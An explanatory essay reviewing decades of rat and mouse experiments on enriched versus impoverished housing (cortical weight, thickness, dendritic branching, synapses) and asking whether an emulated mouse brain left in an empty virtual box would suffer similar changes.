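# Brain changes from enriched and impoverished housing, and what they imply for emulated brains

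## Housing conditions, plastic brains and brain emulation

In laboratory research, environmental enrichment means keeping animals in groups, in large cages, with objects that the experimenters change every day or every few days. Since the early 1960s, neuroscientists have compared the brains of rats and mice from such cages with those of animals from ordinary or bare ones. They find that the animals from the enriched cages have a heavier and thicker cortex (the outer layer of the brain), among other differences. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's behaviour by running the same internal processes. If an emulation's connections could change with experience, as a living brain's do, the cage experiments might bear on how people ought to keep it.

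If researchers emulated an adult mouse's brain, connected it to a virtual body and left it in an empty virtual box for a month, would its simulated wiring decline as a caged rat's does? If it did, would that be bad for the emulation? A month is a reasonable test. Scientific American's *Brain Changes in Response to Experience* reports that 30 days in a lively or a dull environment is enough to produce distinct differences in a rat's brain anatomy and chemistry.

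### The three housing conditions

Most of the vocabulary comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. Rosenzweig and Bennett (1996), in *Psychobiology of plasticity*, describe the arrangements the group used most. In the enriched condition, ten to twelve rats share a large cage with a variety of objects, which the experimenters change daily. In the standard colony condition, three rats live in an ordinary laboratory cage with food and water, though *Rat brain* (Bennett, Rosenzweig and Diamond, 1969) gives the number as two or three. In the impoverished condition, a rat lives alone in a cage the same size as the standard colony's.

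*Effects of Environmental Enrichment and Impoverishment on Rat Cerebral Cortex* (Diamond, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 1972) describes three housing conditions. The enriched cage measured 70 by 70 by 46 centimetres and held a daily selection of ladders, tunnels, swings and similar toys. The rats in it also explored a maze for half an hour a day. The impoverished cage measured 34 by 20 by 20 centimetres. It had solid side walls, so the rat could neither see nor touch another rat, and stood in a separate, rather quiet room. The standard colony cage was similar in size but had wire sides. All the rats had unlimited food and water.

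The isolated rats in impoverished housing had more floor space each than the enriched rats, 680 square centimetres compared with 410 to 490. They lacked company and things to do, and extra space does not seem to make up for that. Henderson (1970), in *Brain weight increases resulting from environmental enrichment*, found that the brains of mice in a large bare cage were no heavier than those of mice in a small bare one. So making the virtual box bigger would probably not help the emulated mouse much.

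The impoverished condition is mild. The experimenters did not blind or starve the rats, and Rosenzweig and Bennett contrast their "rather mild and natural treatment" with experiments in which researchers close an animal's eye. A rat alone in a bare cage can still smell and chew food and hear some noise from the room. A programmer who gives an emulated brain only an empty virtual box could easily create a poorer environment than any cage in this literature.

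Later laboratories have enriched cages in different ways. Bengoetxea, Ortuzar and colleagues (2012), in *Enriched and Deprived Sensory Experience Induces Structural Changes and Rewires Connectivity*, describe cages with toys of different colours and shapes, tunnels, nesting material, a shelter and usually a running wheel, though some researchers doubt that exercise should be part of enrichment. Neal, Kent and colleagues (2018), in *Enriched Environment Exposure Enhances Social Interactions and Oxytocin Responsiveness*, used rocks, sticks and coconut shells. Their comparison group was eight rats in a cage as large as the enriched one, and even their isolated rats got a square of nesting material. The housing of an "isolated" or "control" animal in 2018 was therefore somewhat different from that of its counterpart in 1972.

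The names also depend on what counts as normal. Neal and colleagues point out that a complex cage may be closer to a rat's natural environment. In that case, the enriched animals are the normal ones and the standard cage is already a deprived setting. If a mouse scanned for emulation came from a standard colony cage, its emulation starts with a standard colony brain, and any "decline" in the empty box is measured from that baseline.

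### From Hebb's pet rats to controlled cages

The idea that use changes the brain is older than the experiments on housing. Neal and colleagues trace it to Michele Malacarne, an Italian anatomist who reported in the late eighteenth century that trained animals had more folds in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Little came of this until 1947, when the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb reported that rats reared as pets in his home solved problems better than rats reared in laboratory cages.

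Hebb (1949) gives a fuller account in *The Organization of Behavior*. He took home two litters of rats, of which seven animals survived to be tested, and let them run about the house much of the time. He then gave these pets and 25 cage-reared rats from the same colony a kind of intelligence test made up of 21 small maze problems. The food was always in the same place, and the score depended on how often a rat entered a wrong part of the maze. All seven pets scored in the top third of the combined group, and their lead grew towards the end of the testing.

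Hebb considered the objection that the pets did better because they were tamer and less upset by handling. He argued that the cage-reared rats should then have caught up as they got used to him, but they fell further behind. Among the cage-reared rats, his measure of tameness and motivation also hardly correlated with the test score (0.13). This is a fair reply to that objection, but all the pets came from two litters, so heredity could account for some of their advantage. Hebb also tested only the rats' behaviour and did not examine their brains.

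He also concluded that the effect of early experience was permanent, but Rosenzweig and Bennett could not replicate that part. In three tests, their impoverished rats tended to catch up with the enriched ones over a series of trials.

Hebb's students replaced the house with laboratory equipment. One of them, B. Hymovitch, published an experiment on rearing conditions in 1952, and a later McGill University thesis, *The effect of rearing conditions on maze learning* (1962), based its conditions on his. The "free environment" in the thesis was a wooden box, 30 by 60 inches and 6 inches high, with a wire screen.

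The Berkeley group knew Hebb's ideas directly, since one member had attended his seminar at Harvard in the summer of 1947, but it came to housing experiments indirectly. Its members were looking for a relation between brain chemistry and problem-solving in rats when they noticed that training seemed to alter the chemistry. Because training rats is slow and expensive, they put the animals in different cages instead, assuming that a rat with plenty to explore would more or less train itself. They took the cage design from Hebb's students. To control for heredity, they randomly assigned littermates of the same sex to the different conditions. In *Chemical and anatomical plasticity of brain*, Bennett, Diamond and Krech (1964) reported that the enriched animals had a heavier and thicker cortex.

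### Neurons, connections and plasticity

A neuron is a cell that receives signals, mostly on dendrites that branch out from the cell body, and sends its own signals down a long fibre called the axon. Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses, where the sending cell typically releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses that make firing more likely are called excitatory, and in the cortex most of them sit on dendritic spines, which are tiny protrusions on the dendrites. Researchers therefore often count a neuron's spines to estimate how many connections it has.

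Software has detected about 523 million synapses among roughly 120,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, or more than 4,000 per neuron, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). As of September 2025, that cubic millimetre was the largest piece of mouse brain with a dense wiring diagram. No one had a full diagram, or connectome, of a mouse brain, so an emulated mouse remains hypothetical.

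The housing studies often refer to two parts of the brain, the cortex and the hippocampus. The cortex is the brain's outer sheet, and its regions have partly different functions. The occipital cortex, at the back, mainly processes vision, and the somesthetic cortex mainly processes touch. The hippocampus is a curved structure beneath the cortex that animals need to remember places and events. Adult rodents still produce new neurons in one part of it, the dentate gyrus.

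Plasticity is lasting change in a nervous system caused by its activity or experience. Existing synapses can become stronger or weaker, and synapses can also form or disappear, which is called structural plasticity. An emulation can model a change in strength just by changing a number attached to a connection, but to model structural plasticity it must be able to add and delete connections.

How plastic a brain is depends on its age and on the kind of experience. Vision is the standard example. In rodents, many neurons in the visual cortex respond to both eyes, though more to the one on the opposite side. If one eye is closed in a young animal, these neurons shift towards the open eye. Bengoetxea and colleagues report that this shift is strongest at around 25 days of age, weaker at 95 days and absent after 110 days. Such a window is called a critical period. The effects of housing are not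 confined to one. Rosenzweig and Bennett cite similar brain changes in rats placed in enriched or impoverished cages at 285 days old. An emulation of an adult mouse could therefore still be affected by living in an empty box, even long after its visual critical period.

### Simulation and emulation

Whether the emulated mouse has any plasticity depends on what sort of model it is. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish simulations, which reproduce a system's outward results, from emulations, which produce those results by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description.

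They also give a stricter version. Describe a brain by its state *x* at each moment, a rule *f* that turns the present state and the inputs *I* into the next state, and a rule *g* that turns the state into outputs *O*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer model has its own state *X* and its own rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the brain if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if *F* is also the same as the brain's rule *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

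Whether monotonous housing can change the emulated mouse's wiring depends on how the modeller represents the connections. If they belong to the state *x*, then *f* has to include the rules by which activity creates and removes them, and a month of monotonous input can leave a different network. If the modeller builds them into *F* as constants, the wiring stays the same. A model of this second sort might match a real mouse quite well for a few seconds, but it could not degrade or learn anything that requires new connections.

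Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Similarly, a program that had learned to imitate the behaviour of isolated mice might act like an isolated mouse without containing anything that corresponds to a lost synapse.

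They also set a threshold, the "minimal brain emulation", below which a model does not count as an emulation. Their scale for plasticity starts with a completely static network and passes through short-term changes and more extensive rules for adjusting synapses. A minimal brain emulation requires "full dynamic plasticity, including growth and pruning of connections". By that standard, a model with frozen wiring is not an emulation, however well it behaves. This is a demanding stipulation. People can still run less complete models, and simplified models of worm and fly nervous systems already exist.

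An emulation would not have to repeat the exact history of its original. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that brains have chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until two copies diverge. They suggest a looser standard, requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. That is enough here, because the cage experiments compare group averages and do not require predicting which spines a given mouse will lose.

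Choosing a "suitable level of description" is a harder problem, because housing affects more than neurons. Bengoetxea and colleagues list changes in blood vessels, in supporting cells called astrocytes, and in growth factors, which are molecules that help cells grow and survive. Some of these may contribute to the changes in wiring, and others may be side effects. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open, empirical question which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

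In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) includes adequate virtual or real embodiment as part of emulation. An emulated mouse in a box therefore has whiskers and paws in some form, and something to feel with them, even if only the floor.

### From the cage to the emulation

The argument that the empty box would harm the emulated mouse can now be written out.

1. Weeks in a barren cage, as against a richer one, change the wiring of an animal's brain.
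2. An emulation of that brain would contain the mechanisms responsible, and a barren virtual world would drive them in the same direction.
3. The resulting change would be bad for the emulation.

All three claims have to hold, and they need different kinds of evidence. Experiments on caged animals provide direct evidence for or against the housing claim. The main dispute there is over the baseline. A bare cage might destroy connections a rat already has, or it might only fail to provide the experience that would have made new ones. The measured gap between an enriched and an impoverished rat can be the same in both cases, so Diamond and colleagues added standard colony rats to the comparison.

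Whether the claim about mechanisms holds depends partly on engineering, since people will decide what to put into the model. The definition of a minimal brain emulation requires growth and pruning, but Zanichelli and colleagues are explicit that meeting the minimum does not make a model faithful. An emulation with slightly wrong pruning rules might lose connections even in a very rich virtual world, or keep all of them in an empty one.

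The emulation literature helps least with the claim about harm. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the term "mind emulation" for a model of a brain so accurate that it also gives rise to experience, as a mind does. They leave ethics aside, as do Zanichelli and colleagues. Even for a living rat, a thinner cortex is not obviously bad in itself. It might matter because of what the rat can no longer do, or it might not matter to the rat at all. A month alone in the box with nothing to do might also be miserable for a creature that can feel misery, even if none of its synapses change. Freezing an emulation's wiring would therefore protect it from degradation but not from this kind of misery.

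## Weight and thickness of the cortex in the Berkeley rat experiments

The claim about housing is the only one of the argument's three claims with a long record of direct tests, the first of which involved weighing brain tissue. Starting around 1960 at Berkeley, the psychologists Mark Rosenzweig and David Krech, the biochemist Edward Bennett and the anatomist Marian Diamond compared the brains of rats from enriched and impoverished cages. An enriched rat's cortex was typically about 5% heavier than that of its isolated brother. Much of the work went into showing that such a small difference was real and that housing had caused it.

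### How the experiments worked

Rosenzweig, Krech and colleagues (1961) describe the basic design in *Effects of Environmental Complexity and Training on Brain Chemistry and Anatomy*. At weaning, about 25 days after birth, they randomly assigned one rat from each pair of male littermates to the enriched condition and the other to the impoverished condition. The rats lived in these conditions for 80 days, whereas many later experiments lasted only 30.

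In 1961, the enriched rats had company, toys, a daily maze session, daily handling and some formal training. Bennett and Rosenzweig (1977), in *Behavioral and Biochemical Methods to Study Brain Responses to Environment and Experience*, report that the training added nothing to the brain differences, so the Berkeley group had dropped it by 1968. The maze sessions made no measurable contribution either, and the group stopped using them around 1970.

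At the end of an experiment, the rats went to the laboratory under code numbers, so the people who dissected the brains did not know which cage each animal had come from. They killed the two littermates in each pair one after the other, in random order. A technician laid a small plastic template on the brain to mark out one sample in the visual area and one in the somesthetic area, then removed the rest of the cortex. Each piece was weighed on a balance accurate to a tenth of a milligram.

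These precautions mattered because measurement errors could easily be as large as the effect. When the technicians divided a brain into 15 pieces, evaporation alone took 5 to 8% of its weight. Brothers went through the same procedure one right after the other, so evaporation could obscure a difference between the groups but was unlikely to create one. Krech, Rosenzweig and Bennett (1962), in *Effects of Complex Environment and Blindness on Rat Brain*, took an extra precaution in an experiment that included blinded rats: one person killed each animal and covered its eyes with a strip of adhesive before handing the head to the dissector.

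### An unexpected change in weight

The group was looking for a chemical change and came across the change in weight by accident. Its members were measuring acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine, one of the chemicals with which neurons signal to each other. They expected a stimulating environment to raise the enzyme's activity. (The early papers report cholinesterase, a slightly broader class, but Krech and colleagues put acetylcholinesterase at 95% or more of what they measured.)

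In 42 pairs of rats from four strains, the enriched rats' enzyme activity per milligram of tissue was higher outside the cortex, as expected, but lower in the sensory samples of the cortex. The same thing had happened in the group's previous experiment, and nobody had a good explanation. A difference in weight explained the drop. The enriched rats' cortex was about 4% heavier, while its total enzyme activity was only 1 or 2% higher, a rise too small to be statistically significant in that experiment. If weight rises by 4% and total activity by 2%, activity per milligram falls by about 2%.

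Whole-brain weight differed by less than 1%, and the parts outside the cortex were, if anything, a little lighter in the enriched rats. Faster growth of the entire brain would not produce that pattern. Rosenzweig and colleagues then re-examined the weights from the earlier experiment. The small sensory samples had been 5% heavier in the enriched rats, but the larger dorsal cortex, which forms the upper surface of the brain, had been only 2% heavier, a difference that was not significant.

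Later experiments gave somewhat larger figures. By 1962 Krech and colleagues reported typical differences of about 5% in cortical weight and 3% in total enzyme activity. In a review chapter from the late 1970s, Rosenzweig and Bennett put the difference at 2 to 3% for the whole brain, about 5% for the cortex and 1 to 2% for the rest of the brain. The occipital cortex often differed by 8% or more.

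### Why the group compared brothers

The enzyme figures from 1961 show how the group could detect such small effects. In the sensory samples, average activity per milligram was 61.3 units in the enriched rats and 62.9 in the impoverished rats. As a percentage of the impoverished value, the difference is

(61.3 − 62.9) / 62.9 = −0.025, or −2.5%.

Among the impoverished rats alone, the strain averages ranged from 57.8 to 69.6 units, a gap about seven times as large as the 1.6-unit effect of housing. Anyone who put unrelated rats into the two conditions would have had to detect that effect against the variation between strains.

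Brothers share a strain and a litter, so subtracting one brother's value from the other's removes whatever the two have in common. Rosenzweig and colleagues report F = 6.92 for the paired comparison. The square root of F, about 2.6, is the average difference divided by its standard error. The average difference was 1.6 units, so the standard error was about 1.6/2.6, or 0.6 units. Multiplying this by the square root of 42, the number of pairs, gives a typical variation from pair to pair of about 4 units. A single pair is therefore almost no evidence of an effect, and many pairs must have differed in the opposite direction from the average, but the average over 42 pairs is precise enough to distinguish from zero.

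If the analysis had ignored strain and litter, the standard error would have been at least 1.1 units, judging by the strain averages and the same test statistic. The difference would then have been about 1.4 standard errors from zero, and researchers usually want about 2. Sorting the rats by strain would have removed much of this noise, and comparing littermates also removes differences due to mother and birth date.

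The group's most consistent early measure was the ratio of enzyme activity per milligram in the sensory cortex to activity per milligram in the rest of the brain. Housing changed the two in opposite directions, so the ratio changed more than either did. It was 4.6% lower in the enriched rats than in the impoverished ones (371 against 389, on an arbitrary scale), and the enriched brother had the lower ratio in 35 of the 42 pairs.

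Heredity also affected the weight of the cortex more than housing did, and the largest difference between strains in the weight of the whole cortex was about five times the largest difference between housing conditions. One strain did better than another on several learning tests even though its brain was lighter. A light cortex alone therefore does not show that a rat is worse off or less able, and the same caution would apply to any single number that summarised the state of an emulated brain.

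### Thickness, and which regions changed most

Diamond's measurements of thickness could locate the changes more exactly than weighing, which gives one number for a large block of cortex. She and her assistants cut the preserved brains into slices 10 or 20 thousandths of a millimetre thick, projected the slices at 22.5 times their real size, traced the outlines and measured the cortex on the tracing with a ruler. They left out the cortex's outermost layer because housing had made no difference there.

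The first studies by Diamond and colleagues, published in 1964, 1966 and 1967, covered rats housed from 25 to 105 days of age, with 11 to 29 pairs depending on the slice. The occipital cortex was significantly thicker in the enriched rats, but the somesthetic cortex was not. With 30-day periods, they found differences in both. Their 1972 paper compares those thickness measurements with the group's cortical weights. Each cell below gives the average difference between the enriched and impoverished rats, with positive values meaning the enriched rats had more, followed by the number of pairs in which the enriched brother had the higher value.

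| Age during the experiment | Region | Thickness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–55 days | Somesthetic | 2.2% (20 of 31) | 4.7% (99.5 of 135) |
| 25–55 days | Occipital | 4.6% (23 of 30) | 10.4% (116 of 135) |
| 60–90 days | Somesthetic | 3.6% (38 of 50) | 4.9% (66.5 of 87) |
| 60–90 days | Occipital | 6.2% (45 of 50) | 7.8% (64.5 of 87) |

(The half pairs are presumably ties.) The occipital cortex changed more than the somesthetic cortex on both measures and at both ages. Krech and colleagues found heavier cortex in enriched rats even when both brothers were blind, which suggests that the difference doesn't arise only because the toys gave enriched rats more to look at.

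Exceptions were common. In the older group, the isolated brother's somesthetic cortex was as thick as the enriched brother's, or thicker, in 12 of 50 pairs. An experimenter who kept one emulated mouse in an empty box could not expect to recognise the effect of the box from that one brain. The experimenter would need several emulations or, better, two copies of the same emulation in different environments, because the copies would be more closely matched than any pair of littermates.

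In the younger rats, the differences in weight are also more than twice the differences in thickness. This is odd because the template fixed the area of each sample, so a heavier sample should be correspondingly thicker. The mismatch may be partly due to differences between the animals measured, since the weights come from 13 experiments and the thickness measurements from three. Diamond and colleagues report that the mismatch is statistically significant but do not explain it. The direction of the effect in young rats is secure, but its exact size is less certain.

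In 1996, Rosenzweig and Bennett recalled that their first reports met with "scepticism and incredulity". Hebb told them that the more important the claim, the more careful the tests should be. They responded mainly by repeating the experiment. Between 1966 and 1969 the group ran 13 experiments on rats aged 25 to 55 days and eight on rats aged 60 to 90 days, and the average weight difference favoured the enriched rats in all 21. Macmillan's textbook figure *Experience affects brain development* reports significant results in 14 of 16 repetitions of the early work. Bennett and Rosenzweig wrote that a laboratory in Argentina also found heavier brains in enriched rats, after only four days in a particularly elaborate set of cages.

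### Age and length of stay

The effect also appeared in older rats, although the group had started at weaning because it supposed that only young brains would respond. In 18 pairs housed from 105 to 185 days of age, the upper part of the occipital cortex was 4 to 5% thicker in the enriched rats. Fewer areas showed significant differences than in the 30-day experiments, partly because there were fewer animals, but the results did not differ significantly from those of rats housed for 80 days from the age of 25 days.

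The oldest rats in this work were 904 days old at the end of their experiment, which Diamond (2001) describes in *Response of the Brain to Enrichment*. The group kept them three to a cage until they were 766 days old, then moved half of them to enriched cages for the remaining 138 days. The enriched half developed a significantly thicker cortex, and Diamond reports that the increase was much like that of young adults after 30 days of enrichment. Several rats had died in an earlier old-age experiment, so in this one the experimenters held each rat for a few minutes a day, hoping to prolong its life. The result applies to rats hardy enough to reach an exceptional age. The experiment compared enriched cages with ordinary ones, so it doesn't show how isolation affects old rats.

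It is less clear whether young rats respond more strongly. Rosenzweig and Bennett say that the effects appear somewhat faster in younger animals and are often larger. The occipital weights fit that, with a 10.4% difference in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one, but the difference in thickness was larger in the older group.

Bennett and Rosenzweig found that the enriched rats' cortex was 2.2% heavier after just four days. The weight ratio of cortex to the rest of the brain differed by only 0.2%, however, so the rest of the brain must have been about 2% heavier too. The difference in the ratio grew to 1.7% after eight days and 2.3% after twelve. Housing therefore seems to affect the weight of the whole brain first, with the difference specific to the cortex appearing a little later. Changes in cortical thickness take about as long to appear. Diamond reports no measurable change after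 one day, and after four days a change only in an area next to the primary visual cortex.

Rosenzweig and Bennett found that putting the animals in the different environments for two hours a day, over 30 or 54 days, had effects similar to keeping them there around the clock.

The more surprising claim is that the difference peaks at about 30 days and then shrinks. Diamond and colleagues cite cortical weights that followed this course, and their thickness measurements seem to show the same pattern. In 23 of 26 places on the cortex, the difference was significantly larger for rats housed from 60 to 90 days of age than for rats housed from 25 to 105 days. But those groups differed in starting age as well as length of stay. Comparing 25 to 55 days with 25 to 105 days is fairer, because both groups started at weaning. The shorter stay still gave the larger difference in 23 of 24 places, but the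 gap was significant in only four. Measurements at neighbouring places on the same brains are not independent, so the agreement across 23 places is weaker evidence than it seems. On this evidence, the difference probably declines after 30 days, but not steeply.

Diamond suggests that the enriched cage becomes monotonous after a while, even with changing toys. That is plausible, but a late gain in the isolated rats would also narrow the gap, and the measurements cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

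Cummins, Walsh and Budtz-Olsen (1973), in *Environmentally-induced Changes in the Brains of Elderly Rats*, pointed out that the evidence for a rise and fall came from stays of only 15 to 160 days, though a rat can live several times as long. The effect over most of a lifetime was therefore unknown, which matters to anyone who might leave an emulation running for years. Rosenzweig and Bennett mention one much longer experiment, in which the cortex was lighter after 300 days of isolation than after 300 days of enrichment. The difference had not disappeared by then, but one late measurement is not enough to tell whether it had peaked at 30 days, levelled off or started growing again.

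If the emulated mouse responded as the rats did, a month in the empty box would produce about as large a difference as any stay of up to 160 days, and there is no reason to think a year would produce one twelve times as large.

### Handling, exercise, body weight and water

Even if the difference is real, something other than a varied environment might cause it. In the early experiments, the experimenters handled the enriched rats daily but touched the isolated ones mainly to weigh them. The enriched rats also had more room to run about together. In 1964 Bennett and colleagues wrote that, according to their control experiments, the changes "cannot be attributed primarily to differential handling or locomotor activity". The word "primarily" allows for some contribution from either. By 1972 Diamond and colleagues were making the stronger claim that neither extra handling nor extra movement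 was required to produce the changes, and that stress was not a factor.

In a later experiment with such a control, Bennett and Rosenzweig put food on the floor of a cage and water above a flat plastic box, so that a rat living alone had to crawl through the box to drink. For some rats the box contained a maze that the experimenters changed every day, and for others it was empty. After 30 days, the rats with the empty box had brains like those of their impoverished littermates, while the maze rats differed from both. Bennett, Rosenzweig and colleagues report that the maze rats' gains included heavier samples of cortex.

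The rats ran these trials by themselves, so nobody had to pick them up and place them in the maze. Crawling back and forth through a box was evidently not enough to change the brain, either. The amount of movement was not perfectly matched, because the maze rats had to go around barriers and probably walked further. The experiment makes it very unlikely that movement alone explains the difference, but it does not show that exercise has no effect.

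Krech and colleagues found that the isolated rats were about 8% heavier than their enriched littermates, which they attributed to inactivity. Rosenzweig, Bennett and Diamond noted in 1972 that rats caged singly also eat more. Heavier rats tend to have heavier brains, so body weight should have given the isolated rats a heavier cortex, but it was lighter.

The Berkeley group answered the objection about body weight more fully than any other early objection. Krech and colleagues point out that dividing brain weight by body weight makes the effect look even larger. That correction is doubtful, since a rat that grows fat in a small cage doesn't need a bigger brain. Rosenzweig and Bennett prefer to divide the weight of the cortex by the weight of the rest of the brain. Both parts vary with body weight, so the ratio largely cancels its influence, and the difference between the groups remains highly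 significant.

The extra weight might also have been water. Rosenzweig and colleagues acknowledged in 1961 that they had measured only wet tissue and could not tell whether it had grown in volume, density or both. Bennett and colleagues followed up in 1969 with a paper on wet and dry weights, which reported that the cortex of enriched rats had a greater wet weight than that of either standard colony rats or isolated rats.

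The chemical measurements give a stronger reason to doubt that water explains the extra weight. If the enriched cortex had only taken up water, its protein would have stayed the same, and since total enzyme activity was slightly higher, activity per unit of protein would have risen. The fall in the ratio of enzyme activity in the cortex to that in the rest of the brain should then have disappeared when the group measured activity per unit of protein. Krech and colleagues found the same pattern of ratios whether they used tissue weight or protein. Rosenzweig and Bennett also report more protein in the enriched cortex. The thickness results also count against water, because the difference showed up equally well in frozen slices and in brains embedded by a method that shrinks the tissue. Some of the extra weight may still be water, especially in the first few days, when the whole brain differs,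 but the enriched cortex clearly had more solid tissue as well.

These measurements did not show what the extra tissue consisted of. The 1961 paper lists several possibilities: larger cell bodies, more extensive branches, more supporting cells, more of the fatty insulation around axons and more blood vessels. Any of them would make the cortex heavier, but an emulation that represented only neurons and their connections would leave out the last three. To find out whether the wiring had changed, researchers had to look at individual neurons under a microscope.

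## Microscope studies of dendrites, spines and synapses

In the 1970s and 1980s, neuroscientists examined neurons under the microscope and found that part of the extra tissue in an enriched rat's visual cortex was dendrites and the synapses on them. The dendrites had grown longer and branched more. In some other regions, enriched housing leaves dendrites unchanged, and in at least one it shortens them.

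### Branching in the visual cortex

Neurons in the cortex are so densely packed that if all of them took up a stain, a slice would look solid black. Golgi staining avoids this because its metal salts fill only a small fraction of the neurons, but fill those almost completely, down to the spines. An experimenter can then trace and measure a single neuron's dendrites.

One common measure is branch order. A dendrite leaving the cell body is a first-order branch. If it forks, it forms two second-order branches, and if both of those fork, they form four third-order branches. Counting the branches of each order shows whether a neuron has grown new dendrites from its cell body or added branches further out. Another method is to draw concentric circles around the cell body and count how often the dendrites cross each one.

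Fred Volkmar and William Greenough reported in 1972 that neurons in the visual cortex of enriched rats branched more. In a follow-up, *Pattern of dendritic branching in occipital cortex of rats* (1973), Greenough and Volkmar found differences of 25% or more in the extent and branching of the dendrites. In the same year, the Berkeley group reported about 10% more spines per unit of length on basal dendrites, which spread out from the base of the cell body. These percentages can be much larger than the 5% difference in the weight of the cortex because dendrites make up only part of the tissue and their thin outer branches add little weight.

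Dendrites can keep growing in old rats, even in standard colony cages. *Occipital cortical morphology of the rat* reports that third- and fourth-order branches became more frequent between 414 and 630 days of age in both enriched and standard colony housing.

### Why researchers count synapses per neuron

If dendrites are 25% longer and carry 10% more spines per unit of length, each neuron should have 1.25 × 1.10 = 1.375 times as many spines, or about 37% more. That is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different experiments. It also counts spines rather than synapses. A more direct method is to count synapses and neurons in the same region and divide:

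synapses per neuron = (synapses per mm³) / (neurons per mm³)

In 1985, Turner and Greenough measured the number of synapses per neuron in the visual cortex of rats that had spent 30 days in different cages, starting at weaning. The enriched rats had more synapses per neuron than both rats kept alone and rats kept in small groups in ordinary cages. The comparison with the group-housed rats shows that the difference does not depend on isolation.

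Synapses per neuron is a better measure than synapses per cubic millimetre because enriched housing also changes the volume of the cortex. The cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with 523 million synapses and 120,000 neurons has about 4,360 synapses per neuron. If that tissue swelled by 5% without gaining synapses or neurons, a cubic millimetre would hold only 498 million synapses and about 114,000 neurons. The synapse density would fall even though no synapses had been lost, but the ratio would stay the same. If every neuron instead gained 5% more synapses and the tissue expanded by 5% to make room, the density would not change. The ratio can also mislead, since it rises if neurons die and their synapses on other cells survive, but a thicker cortex makes that an unlikely explanation here.

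This problem affects how to read the largest study of the question, *Experience modifies the synaptome architecture in the developing and adult mouse brain* (2026). Woods, Günar and colleagues used mice whose excitatory synapses carried fluorescent labels on two proteins. They compared 23 mice raised in enriched cages from birth to three months with 29 raised in standard cages, and mapped an average of about 24 million synapses per mouse across 100 brain regions. Synapse density was, if anything, slightly lower in the enriched mice, with a median difference of 3% across regions.

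Woods and colleagues measured density, so their mice could still have gained a few synapses per neuron. If the cortex had expanded by 5%, a 3% drop in density would mean about 2% more synapses in total (1.05 × 0.97 ≈ 1.02). A 37% gain is much harder to reconcile with their result, because even with that expansion, density would have had to rise by about 30%. They acknowledge that other enriched cages might produce more synapses, and that their labels would miss any synapse containing neither protein. Even so, the large gains in the rat visual cortex probably don't apply to the whole brain or to every enriched cage.

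The mix of synapses did change in these mice. The team sorted synapses into 37 subtypes by size, shape and protein content, and found that some subtypes became rarer and others more common. Subtypes with long-lived proteins were the most likely to decline. In a second experiment, female mice aged 6 to 12 months spent one month in enriched cages, and the same broad pattern appeared. The team's simplest explanation is that existing synapses switch from one subtype to another. A model that recorded only which neurons connect to which would not capture such a change, so an emulated mouse's surroundings could affect it even if its connectome stayed the same.

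The tissue around the neurons also changes. Bengoetxea and colleagues report more and larger astrocytes, a higher density of oligodendrocytes (the cells that insulate axons) and a denser network of blood vessels.

### Regions that do not change, or shrink

Enriched housing affects the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, differently from other parts of the cortex. Researchers had long assumed that the effect was much the same throughout the cortex. Rats need the medial part of the prefrontal cortex for flexible behaviour, such as ceasing to fear something that is no longer dangerous.

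Ashokan, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *Complex housing causes a robust increase in dendritic complexity and spine density*, studied two neighbouring areas, the prelimbic and infralimbic cortex. They started with seven-week-old male rats living in pairs in standard cages and moved some, in groups of four, to tall cages with climbing walls, tunnels and varied food, but no running wheel. After 21 days, prelimbic neurons in the enriched rats had over 45% more dendrite and over 40% more spines per unit of length. Most of the extra branching was within about 90 micrometres of the cell body. Infralimbic neurons also had denser spines, but their dendrites showed no clear pattern. They crossed more of the circles used to measure branching, but fewer dendrites left the cell body.

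Kolb and Gibb (2015), in *Plasticity in the prefrontal cortex of adult rats*, review two earlier experiments from their own laboratory with quite different results. The table lists these beside the findings of Ashokan and colleagues, who also cite the results for the motor cortex and the basolateral amygdala, a deeper structure involved in fear.

| Region | Animals and length of stay | Dendrites in enriched animals | Spine density |
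|---|---|---|---|
| Prelimbic cortex | Male rats, 21 days | Over 45% longer | Over 40% higher |
| Infralimbic cortex | Male rats, 21 days | No clear pattern | Higher |
| Medial prefrontal cortex, layer III | Male rats, 16 days | Less complex | Lower |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | Female rats, 3.5 months | No increase | Higher |
| Parietal cortex | Both of those groups | More complex | Higher |
| Basolateral amygdala | 21 days | Shorter | Not given |
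| Motor cortex | Mice, 4–5 months | No change | Not given |

Ashokan and colleagues also mention a null result after 3.5 months for the cingulate cortex, another part of the medial prefrontal region. This result may well come from the experiment on female rats listed in the table, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

Kolb and Gibb admit that their two experiments differed in both sex and length of stay, so they cannot say which caused the different results. They suggest that synapses might decline in the first days of enriched housing and recover later. The 2018 experiment makes that explanation difficult, at least for males, because spine density would have to rise from below the control level on day 16 to 40% above it on day 21. The 2018 experiment also sampled different neurons from theirs, in rats from a different laboratory, which seems a likelier source of the disagreement.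 Even the direction of the effect in the medial prefrontal cortex is still uncertain.

In some brain regions, dendrites respond differently to housing in males and females, but which sex responds more depends on the region. *Sex differences in dendritic response to differential experience* (1984) reports that some neurons in the visual cortex responded less to housing in females than in males. *Sex differences in the dendritic branching of dentate granule cells* reports the opposite pattern in the dentate gyrus, where females from enriched cages had more dendrite per neuron than isolated females, while males showed few differences.

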